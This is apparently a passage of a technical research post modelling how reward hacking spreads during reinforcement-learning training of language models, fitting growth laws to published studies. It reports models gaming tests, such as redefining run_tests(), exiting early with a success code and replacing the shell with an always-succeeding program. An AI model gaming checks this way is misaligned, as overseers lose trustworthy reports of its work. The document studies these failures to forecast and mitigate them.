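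In the 12 main runs where an exploit spread, the first exploit to spread always had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. On logarithmic axes, the step at which it began to spread fell as this product rose, with a slope of −1.03. The ordinary gradient gives a slope of about −1 for a rare behaviour. GRPO gives the same slope when honest attempts supply most of the passes, as they did at the start of these runs, and −1/2 when only the exploit passes. The 12 runs came from just three fine-tuned starting points, so they support the 1/p0 law only over a narrow range and don't measure the slope precisely. In six later runs with only two seeded patterns, the first exploit spread at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

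Without seeding, the patterns appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, and no takeover occurred within 300 steps in any of three control runs. Even if a judge accepted all 19, there would be fewer than 0.03 rewarded exploits per step. In the main runs, each exploit was rewarded 234 to 804 times before it began to spread. At the initial rate without seeding, that many rewards would take about 8,000 to 27,000 steps.

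Predicting a midpoint this way requires measuring a very small share. The research group EleutherAI tried to do so with importance sampling. Its researchers started responses with words that lead towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to choose those words. To find natural-sounding openings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then took the first words of the reasoning the copy wrote.

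The estimates were far too low while exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, the true rate was about 3 in 10,000 and the estimate was 3 in a billion. An error of this size would add 11.5 to the starting deficit in log-odds under the replicator equation, and would multiply the predicted wait by 100,000 under the ordinary gradient. The method missed the most common route to an exploit. At the third checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits looked like accidents, following reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

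The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the types of exploit that later exceeded 10% from those that did not. But this test was easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The models were also trained by supervised fine-tuning on examples, which, unlike reinforcement learning, can make a behaviour more likely even if the model never samples it.

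Even a good measurement of the starting share would not be enough to predict the midpoint. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which half the responses hacked, which is the midpoint. Some models with higher starting rates of hacking reached the midpoint later than models with lower rates. For the same starting model, the onset also changed with the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts.

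### Transfer between prompts

An exploit's share can differ from prompt to prompt. Let $u_x$ be its log-odds on prompt x, and suppose that training averages the gradient over N prompts. The selection term for prompt x is then

$$\frac{du_x}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)\,\Delta_y\;\nabla u_x\cdot\nabla u_y.$$

The inner product measures how much an update on prompt y moves the choice on prompt x. If the prompts had separate parameters, the inner product between different prompts would be zero, and each prompt would receive only its own 1/N of the update. If $\nabla u$ were the same on every prompt, each prompt would receive the whole update. With a thousand similar prompts, perfect transfer therefore makes an exploit spread a thousand times as fast as no transfer.

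Models seem to differ in transfer, meaning how readily hacking learned on some problems spreads to others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that in reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless asked to look for hacks. In supervised fine-tuning, hacking spread across problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 family. The researchers suspect that Qwen's weak transfer explains its slow reinforcement-learning results, but they did not directly compare the two families in reinforcement learning.

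Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that learns these transfer effects from data. It gives each prompt its own probabilities of a correct, hacking or other response, samples a batch, and updates the logits on every prompt using a fitted table of how prompts influence one another. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict the median onset of five other runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, so chance alone moves the midpoint considerably.

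The simulator also identified the prompts whose hacks spread most to others. One of the top three was a colouring problem for which the model had hard-coded the answers to the visible examples. In that environment, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and deliberate hard-coding was much rarer. Both earn the reward, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This could be because hard-coding transfers better, since writing out the expected answers works on every problem and a particular bug does not.

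Judging from the formula, the exploit's spread also depends on the fraction of prompts where it works and whether the model can tell which prompts those are. In the coding example, tampering might work on half the prompts and earn nothing on the rest. If the model tampers equally often on all prompts, tampering has a mean reward of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for honest work, and it dies out. If the model tampers only where tampering works, its reward advantage on those prompts is still 0.2, but only half the prompts contribute, so the exploit spreads at half the speed.

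Hard prompts contribute the most to an exploit's growth. Suppose the exploit has the same share on every prompt and learning transfers fully between prompts. The ordinary gradient is then the same whether the model solves every problem 80% of the time or always solves four problems in five and never solves the fifth. GRPO's update differs between the two cases, because the exploit is almost the only way to succeed on a problem the model can't solve. When the exploit's share is 0.1%, it grows about 13 times as fast in the second case if groups are large, but only 1.3 times as fast with groups of eight.

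Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. An exploit spread in seven of the hard-problem runs and none of the easy-problem runs. The researchers point out that a rewarded exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The reward gap probably matters at least as much. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of all responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An exploit accepted 60% of the time is therefore well above average on hard problems and slightly below average on easy ones.

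Their data support including the gap. They tried a second score for each pattern: its share times the gap between its acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Up to a constant, this is how fast a rare exploit's log-odds change under the large-group GRPO law. The second score ranked a pattern that was later exploited above one that was not 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the simpler product.

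Deng and colleagues found that putting easy prompts first led to earlier hacking than many other orders, which the effect of hard prompts may also explain. They suggest that this order concentrates hard prompts late in training, when few correct responses are left to compete with an exploit the model has already found. Orders chosen with the simulator delayed the midpoint by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

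### Honest skill narrows the gap

A model usually gets better at the task during training, which shrinks the exploit's advantage. To see how much this can matter, suppose that tampering always passes, so that the reward gap equals the honest failure rate f. Give honest success a logit of its own, and let training move it at λ times the ordinary rate. The two quantities then obey

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta f\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{df}{dt} = -\eta\lambda\,(1-p)\,f^2(1-f)^2.$$

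The factor 1 − p appears because only honest responses train the model to do honest work. In the table, the exploit starts at 1%, the honest failure rate starts at 20%, and η = 1.

| Learning speed of honest skill, λ | Wait, in steps | Reward gap at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 325 | 0.140 |
| 0.05 | 930 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 6,200 | 0.002 |

Even slow learning of the task greatly delays the takeover, because the exploit's log-odds hardly change while the exploit is rare and the model gets nearly all its practice on honest work. Learning the task also makes the takeover less steep. At λ = 0.1, the exploit's share rises about a hundred times more slowly at the midpoint than with a fixed gap. At λ = 1, the wait would be longer than any real run. Large-group GRPO divides both speeds by the same standard deviation, so it changes the waits but not the gaps in the last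 column.

A model's ability to solve problems honestly often stops improving because some problems are too hard, so cheating keeps its reward advantage and still takes over. In Countdown-Code, some models turned to cheating after their true success rate levelled off, but others replaced correct solutions they were already producing with cheats.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that easier coding problems slowed hacking and lowered its final rate. To check whether hacking was only delayed, they extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates barely changed. If hacking had kept a fixed reward advantage over honest solutions, its share should have kept rising. A reward gap that closes to zero would explain the plateau. The same mechanism might explain why Qwen2.5-3B levelled off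 at about 19% hacking after training on the 5% contaminated data in Countdown-Code, against 45–52% with more contamination, since a later start gives honest solutions more time to catch up in reward.

*Physics of RL* (2026), a LessWrong post, develops this competition into a general toy model. It compares reward-seeking, a model's habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward, with "local" skills learned for one environment at a time. The success rate of each improves with practice. The "skill gap" is the difference between the two success rates, and "learnability" is how fast each can improve. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by starting with a higher success rate, provided the local skill doesn't catch up too fast. It can also win from an equal start if it improves faster.

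With several environments, the outcome depends on which kind of learning transfers between them. If the inclination to seek reward transfers fully between N environments and local skill doesn't transfer at all, every environment adds to the pressure towards reward-seeking in all of them, but local skill improves only from its own environment. This is equivalent to dividing λ by N in the equations above. With ten such environments, the last row of the table becomes the second, and the gap at the midpoint is 0.14 instead of 0.002.

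*Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more diverse training favours reward-seeking. In the paper's simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win rises as its starting share falls, along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The equations above suggest that this happens because, for a rare behaviour, the delay from improving local skill depends mainly on $\lambda/(N p_0)$, so halving the starting share requires about twice as many environments.

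The post offers this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on small models with known skill gaps. One doubtful assumption is that neither behaviour's skill improves the other's, since knowing how to code surely also helps a model that is reasoning about reward. The post notes that such one-way help would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. One commenter objected that the model attaches no penalty to skills. If reward-seeking merely relied on local skill in every environment, training might not favour the extra reasoning.

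### Learning rate and rescaling

In the mean-field equation, doubling the learning rate η halves the time to the midpoint and doubles the slope. But η is an effective rate, so its value has to be estimated from a training run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fits one learning constant to a single GRPO run, then uses measurements of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning to predict how much reward each component will gain. With the same constant, it also predicts whether a misbehaviour will grow or shrink under different reward functions.

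The report calls its equation "replicator-type", but in it a behaviour's log-weight grows in proportion to the behaviour's share times its mean advantage. The factor of the share comes from the ordinary softmax gradient and is absent from the replicator equation, so a reader who took the name literally would expect a rare behaviour to take over far too early.

The effect of the learning rate also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales gradients, so multiplying every reward by ten would leave its steps almost unchanged. The speed of the takeover should therefore depend on how much the exploit contributes to the gradient relative to everything else, including noise. This too is an inference, and it suggests that an exploit could speed up once the model has stopped learning the task, because the remaining gradients are smaller and Adam enlarges the steps.

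Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the average reward is poor. Adam does not correct this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the prompt's share stays negligible. In the paper's experiments, which used PPO with Adam, three of seven text-generation datasets had many such prompts, and training changed the rewards on these prompts much less than on others. GRPO partly addresses the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's own group of rewards.

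Razin and colleagues found that a short phase of supervised fine-tuning helped more than a higher learning rate or an entropy bonus. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. A few examples of a good but rare response can make it learnable, for the same reason that a few cheating examples made an exploit learnable in Countdown-Code.

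As in the simpler models, a KL penalty can stop a takeover partway, and sampling noise spreads out the midpoints of otherwise identical runs. Exploration makes the takeover happen sooner if it makes the exploit appear more often.

### Does a larger reward gap make the takeover steeper?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, an environment in which they could directly set the reward for an exploit. One language model scores a response's quality from 0 to 1, and a second adds a bonus if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, and set the bonus to 0.5.

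Hacking emerged in six of eight settings. Wang and colleagues dated its onset to the step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had both passed set thresholds. This step usually comes before the midpoint. They compared the onset with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

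| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, features associated with success took off sooner. Part of the reason must be the reward gap, which is the bonus plus any difference in quality. If half of the responses without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of those with self-praise succeed. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the gap is about 0.35 for self-praise and 0.52 for certain words. But a gap 1.5 times as large would not alone move the onset from step 478 to step 116. Differences in starting share could explain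 the rest. So could the skill term, if learning the task made some features more common as a side effect.

The two settings without hacking were warm tone in instruction following and format in health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available. The 1/p0 law makes that plausible, but confirming it would require longer runs.

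They then repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives the steps at which the feature's frequency first reached each level.

| Bonus | Certain words, health: 20% | 60% | Steps between | Format, instructions: 20% | 30% | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 168 | 29 | 171 | 311 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 111 | 18 | 171 | 311 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 169 | 312 | 143 |

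If the slope were proportional to the gap, the rise in certain words would have taken about 29, 17 and 9 steps. The results fit the prediction of 17 steps but not the prediction of 9. The format results also contradict proportionality, since more than tripling the bonus changed nothing.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread of the format to its difficulty. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B included certain words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but followed the format only 66% of the time. This difficulty helps explain why the format spreads slowly, but it is a weak explanation of why the bonus has no effect, because a model that succeeds two times in three receives two-thirds of the bonus on average, so a larger bonus still increases its average reward. The difficulty also does not account for the size of the difference in speed. With a bonus of 0.5, the log-odds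 of certain words rose about 26 times as fast as those of the format, though on a different task.

Group normalisation is a more plausible explanation of the results on certain words. A larger bonus widens the gap but also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If the quality scores within a group had a standard deviation of 0.2 and did not depend on the feature, the rise from 20% to 60% would take about 29, 22 and 18 steps, reasonably close to the observed 29, 18 and 20. Under the same assumption, the format would take 140, 104 and 84 steps, but the runs took 140, 140 and 143. Normalisation would completely cancel the effect of a larger bonus only if the quality scores in each group were almost identical.

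Adam could remove some of the remaining dependence on the bonus. But the format also reached 20% at nearly the same step with every bonus, which suggests that the bonus may not have caused its spread at all. The model might have shifted towards three-part answers because the quality judge scored them higher, or as a side effect of learning to follow instructions. In the shared-parameter law, this shift would come from the quality part of the reward gap or from the honest-skill term, neither of which depends on the bonus. Tracking the format's frequency in a run with no bonus would test this.

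## Testing the shape on measured training curves

While a behaviour is rare, all three laws make its share grow in proportion to a power of itself:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^n.$$

The exponent n is 1 for the replicator equation, 3/2 for the large-group law of Rad and colleagues when rewards are clean, and 2 for the ordinary softmax gradient. The factor c is constant if the rewards and the learning rate are. When n is 1, ln p rises in a straight line. For any other n, the chain rule gives

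$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p^{1-n} = (1-n)\,p^{-n}\,\frac{dp}{dt} = -(n-1)\,c,$$

so $1/\sqrt{p}$ falls in a straight line when n is 3/2, and 1/p does when n is 2. Each law also has a quantity that stays straight for the whole takeover:

| Law | Straight while the behaviour is rare | Straight throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (n = 1) | ln p | log-odds u |
| Clean large-group GRPO (n = 3/2) | $1/\sqrt{p}$ | $\sinh(u/2)$ |
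| Ordinary softmax gradient (n = 2) | 1/p | $u + \sinh u$ |

One can test a run by plotting all three quantities against the training step (or the cumulative learning rate, if the rate changes) and seeing which plot is straightest. GRPO also has an exponent of 2 when groups are small or honest attempts supply most of the passes, so a straight plot of 1/p would not distinguish GRPO from the ordinary gradient. A straight plot of the log-odds would be evidence against both.

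Seeing an S in an ordinary plot of the behaviour's share barely helps to distinguish a logistic curve from the ordinary softmax curve. If the two curves agree at 10%, 50% and 90%, they never differ by more than six percentage points. In a batch of 256 responses, sampling error alone is about three points in the middle of the curve.

### What a forecast depends on

Suppose an exploit's share took T steps to rise from 0.1% to 1%, and a developer wants to know when it will reach 50%.

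| Law | Share after T/2 steps | Further wait to the midpoint | 10–90 width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.32% | 2.0T | 1.9T |
| Clean large-group GRPO | 0.23% | 0.45T | 0.25T |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.18% | 0.12T | 0.03T |

If T is 500, the midpoint is about a thousand steps away under the logistic and 60 steps away under the ordinary gradient. A developer who assumed the logistic and checked the model every 200 steps could miss the whole takeover.

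The laws' predictions for the early data, which could show which law fits, differ much less than their forecasts. Halfway through the T steps, the laws predict shares between 0.18% and 0.32%. Telling those two extremes apart with reasonable confidence takes about 5,500 responses, or 21 batches of 256, even if the shares at the start and end of the T steps are known exactly.

### A takeover at around step 90

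*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project from the MATS research programme, gives enough numbers to calculate what each law would predict for a real run. The project trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps, with 16 responses to each prompt and 256 responses per step. Each prompt states that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but not that a solution can replace this function by defining its own run_tests().

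Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses hacked the tests or tried to. In every run without a countermeasure, hacking took over after about 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems afterwards, 79% of responses were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

If hacks started at 0.09% of responses and reached 50% at step 90, their rise from 10% to 90% would take about 56 steps under the logistic, 14 under the clean GRPO law and 2 under the ordinary gradient. A rise within two steps would be too fast for the smooth equation to describe accurately. The post does not make this comparison or give the midpoints needed for it. Its onset figures can't replace them, because it dates a takeover to the step at which hacks outnumber correct responses. When most responses fail, this can happen well before hacks make up half of all responses. If 20% of responses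 were correct, for example, the crossing would come when hacks reached about 20%. The logistic reaches that share after 80% of the time to its midpoint, and the ordinary gradient after 99%.

Other studies use different thresholds. Deng and colleagues date the onset to when half of the responses show hacking, and Wang and colleagues combine two thresholds in CHERRL. A threshold of 2% would place the onset 44%, 79% or 95% of the way to the midpoint, depending on which law the curve follows. Converting one study's onset into another's therefore requires assuming the law that the comparison is supposed to test.

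A batch can also cross a low threshold by chance. In a batch of 256, six hacks are enough to exceed 2%. If the true share is 1%, about 5% of batches will have at least that many, so a false onset within 20 steps is more likely than not.

Runs that never cross the threshold are another problem, because Deng and colleagues record the final training step as their onset. In one of the eight test set-ups, which had a lower learning rate than the rest, the predicted and observed median onsets agree exactly, probably because the typical run never reached one half in either the simulation or the actual training. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error rises from 11.3% to 12.9%.

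The measured curve also depends on what counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues use the same loophole in most of their runs, but count a correct solution as a hack if it comes with rigged tests. *Steering RL Training* puts such responses in a separate category. Counting them as hacks would raise its final hack rate from 79% to 93% and the log-odds from 1.3 to 2.6. The two kinds of response can also follow different curves. In some runs, correct solutions with replaced tests declined late in training and plain hacks took their place. A correct solution earns no extra reward once the response has replaced the tests.

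### How sampling, averaging and smoothing change the shape

When the exploit's share is 0.1%, most batches of 256 contain no exploit, and the log-odds and 1/p are undefined when the observed share is zero. If an analyst drops the empty batches, the remaining ones average 0.44%, so the plotted curve starts about four times too high and looks flatter than it should. A better method is to fit the expected number of exploits directly to the counts, including zeros, as Deng and colleagues did with their simulator.

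Extra sampling from saved checkpoints would help too, since training batches are small. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems before training, about a million in all. At a share of 0.09%, that would give around 900 hacks, enough to measure the share to within a few per cent of its value. Drawing as many responses at each of a few early checkpoints would probably show which law fits better.

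Small samples can also make an old behaviour look new. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the problem-solving strategies of Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 responses per question from each model. The trained model used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 responses in 12.7% of its own. But a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, so the comparison cannot show that training created any of these strategies.

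Averaging over training runs also hides the shape. Suppose that every run jumps from 10% to 90% in two steps, but the midpoints are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 20 steps. The average share then takes about 51 steps to go from 10% to 90%, close to the 56 that the logistic predicts for the LeetCode runs. The averaged curve is within about one percentage point of a logistic everywhere, even though none of the individual runs would be anywhere near logistic. Fitting each run separately, or aligning the runs at their midpoints before averaging, avoids this error.

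Averaging over prompts can produce the opposite error. If a rare exploit grows by 2% per step on half the prompts and by 4% on the other half, its average share grows by 3% per step at first and by nearly 4% later, as the faster prompts come to account for most of it. The log-odds of the average share therefore curve upwards, as they would under the ordinary gradient, even though growth on every prompt is logistic. An average can also hide a problem that affects only some prompts. In the leaky-test experiments, where the overall share of false positives stayed flat or fell, Zhang found that in one run nearly half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs, and that these bugs were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

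Smoothing a single run widens its takeover. For the LeetCode runs, the ordinary-gradient prediction is a two-step jump at step 90. Plotting it as a running average of the previous 20 steps moves the midpoint to step 100 and increases the width to about 16 steps. The wait is then about six times the width, almost exactly the ratio that the clean GRPO law predicts from the same start.

### Hack-rate curves from the UK AI Security Institute

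Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) published hack-rate curves for several models and training conditions in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they reproduced a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to hack Anthropic's own training environments also became misaligned in other ways. They used DAPO to train four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, on competitive programming problems. The test system can be hacked in three ways, one of which is to end the program early with an exit code that signals success.

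In one set of runs, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack at most of the KL penalty strengths tested. With Olmo 32B, a weaker penalty led to earlier hacking. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, some encouraging hacking and others discouraging it. Hacking took over in every case, soonest with the encouraging prompts. All three laws predict this order if encouragement raises the starting share, so the order alone doesn't distinguish between them.

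In another set, the models had learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents instead of from the prompts. Before reinforcement learning, these models hacked very rarely without a hint, and the original models never did. During reinforcement learning, each Olmo model learned to hack in both of its runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either of its runs. When the prompts also described the hacks, all four models learned to hack.

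The flat GPT-OSS curves are consistent with a starting share of hacking too low to take over within the run, but they don't show that the models generally resist hacking. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the larger GPT-OSS model on a more varied set of coding environments without describing any hacks to it, and it found its first hacks fairly easily. They report that Anthropic, by contrast, had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover hacks without prompts or documents.

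Some of the Institute's curves contradict all three laws. In a two-behaviour model with a constant positive reward gap, an exploit's share can only rise, but in one run Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped hacking. In several long runs the reward collapsed almost to zero, and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues cannot explain the collapses and suggest that they may be a fault of the training process.

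DAPO also complicates the straight-line tests. It discards groups in which every response earns the same reward, and many implementations replace them with fresh groups until the batch is full. If only the exploit passes and it is rare, nearly every remaining group contains exactly one exploit, so each step raises the log-odds by about the same amount, however rare the exploit is. The curve is then close to logistic when plotted against training steps, but 1/p is still straight against the number of responses sampled. Golechha and colleagues removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one attempt, which brings their runs closer to this case. If honest attempts often pass, most groups are kept even without an exploit, and the effect disappears.

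None of these studies fits a logistic curve to its hack rates, and a brief literature search found no 2026 paper that does. The simulator by Deng and colleagues comes closest to a fitted law. It weights each sampled response by its normalised advantage, so a rare hack contributes in proportion to how often it occurs, as in the ordinary softmax gradient and GRPO. The simulator's forecasts were accurate, but they are only mild evidence for that weighting because Deng and colleagues did not test a version without it. Lyu and colleagues found that exploits that were more common at the start spread at earlier steps, which also supports the weighting.

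### Why the reward curve is a poor substitute

Published training curves more often show reward than the share of a behaviour. Moya and colleagues point out that the expected reward depends only on how many responses the verifier accepts, and not on how the accepted responses divide between correct ones and hacks. To recover the exploit's share from the reward, one has to know the mean rewards of both behaviours:

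$$p = \frac{J - r_2}{\Delta}.$$

If the honest success rate in the coding example rose from 80% to 90% without any test tampering, this formula, using the original mean rewards, would give an exploit share of 50%.

Changes to the training set-up also affect the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov varied the mixture of environments during training because the models mastered some sooner than others. Partway through training, they added a strongly worded instruction not to hack, and the reward and the hack rate both fell briefly and then recovered. Their models also used many different hacks. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the system's command shell with a program that always reports success. The total hack rate in such a run is therefore the sum of several takeovers with different midpoints.

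### Sigmoids in the logarithm of compute

Researchers have fitted S-curves to the reward, though not the logistic curve of the replicator equation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the pass rate R on held-out problems after an amount of compute C as

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling A. Let f be the fraction of that gain achieved so far. Rearranging gives

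$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = B\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}.$$

In Khatri's curve, the log-odds of f are linear in the logarithm of compute, so every doubling of compute adds B ln 2 to them. A logistic takeover instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds at every step, so if compute per step is constant, the same run cannot follow both curves for long. When B is 1 or less, Khatri's curve is not S-shaped when plotted against compute on a linear axis, because it is steepest at the start.

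Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the formula to the first half of the run, and the second half closely followed the extrapolation. Near the ceiling, the shortfall in their formula shrinks as a power of compute. Under the ordinary gradient and clean GRPO, it likewise shrinks as a power of the number of steps, which would correspond to B = 1 and B = 2 respectively. The shortfall of a logistic curve would shrink exponentially. But a pass rate averaged over problems of varying difficulty could also level off slowly, whatever curve each problem follows.

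Their fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including them made the fits less stable. This is sensible for predicting final performance, but the three laws differ in how a rare behaviour grows early on. They also found that dividing advantages by a standard deviation, whether over each prompt's group or the whole batch, made little difference to performance. Normalisation could still matter for rare exploits, since the laws differ most at shares far below an ordinary pass rate.

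Cheng and colleagues show that a close fit is weak evidence for a formula. They trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code, then fitted both Khatri's sigmoid and a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling, to its benchmark scores. Both formulas had an average R² above 0.99, meaning that they accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores. They could be told apart only when Cheng and colleagues continued training to step 350. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

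They also derive both formulas from the same model, in which gradient ascent on a softmax policy shifts probability between reasoning strategies. Each formula approximates the model to within 1% over a range in which the probability of valid strategies rises by up to 30 percentage points. A sigmoid in log compute can therefore fit well even when the process is ordinary softmax gradient ascent.

### A damped oscillator

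Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, explain the S-curve without any rare behaviour. They treat the expected reward as a weight on a spring, pulled towards a plateau $R_\infty$ and slowed by friction. Momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of each update over into the next, gives the weight its inertia. So does any delay between updating the model and sampling from the new version. For critical damping, the most friction-free case in which the reward doesn't overshoot, the solution is

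$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)\,(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}.$$

The curve starts flat, is steepest at step 1/ω, and then levels off. Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using groups of 4 and 16. They averaged the training reward over two runs of each set-up and fitted this formula to it, with an R² of at least 0.91 in every case. On held-out problems, several fits with groups of 4 had an R² of only about 0.55 to 0.69. They attribute this to too few measurements, since they evaluated the models only every 100 steps.

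An R² of 0.91 is not enough to favour this explanation over the others. A logistic is the wrong law for the ordinary softmax gradient, yet one matched to the exact curve at 10%, 50% and 90% has an R² of 0.99 over a stretch three times the curve's 10–90 width. R² gives most weight to the large changes in the middle and almost none to the long flat start, where the difference between a share of 0.01% and one of 1% barely affects it.

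The oscillator's mechanism also has trouble producing a long wait. Without sampling delay, the paper's formulas imply that under critical damping the steepest point comes at step

$$\frac{1}{\omega} = \frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu},$$

where μ is the momentum. That is step 19 for a common setting of 0.9, and a steepest point at step 200 would need a momentum of 0.99. Ghosh and colleagues expect their own runs to have more friction than the critical case because the learning rate is small, and extra friction makes the flat start shorter relative to the rest of the curve. Their formula also fixes the ratio between the wait and the 10–90 width at one half, whereas all three laws give a ratio of at least 1.6 for a takeover from 0.1%.

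The theories differ most clearly in how the starting share affects timing. In the oscillator formula, a lower starting reward leaves the timing unchanged, whereas all three laws predict a longer wait when the behaviour starts out rarer. Training the same model from several known starting shares would therefore test the mechanism more directly than fitting any single curve more closely.

Group size offers a second test. Ghosh and colleagues predict that it affects the noise but not the average path, and their average reward curves were similar with groups of 4 and 16. Under GRPO's expected update for pass/fail rewards, groups of 16 learn only about 20% faster than groups of 4 when half the responses pass, but 2.2 times as fast when all the passes come from a behaviour with a share of 0.1%. Deng and colleagues found that hacking, which started out rare, took over sooner when they sampled more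 responses per prompt, although this also made each batch larger.
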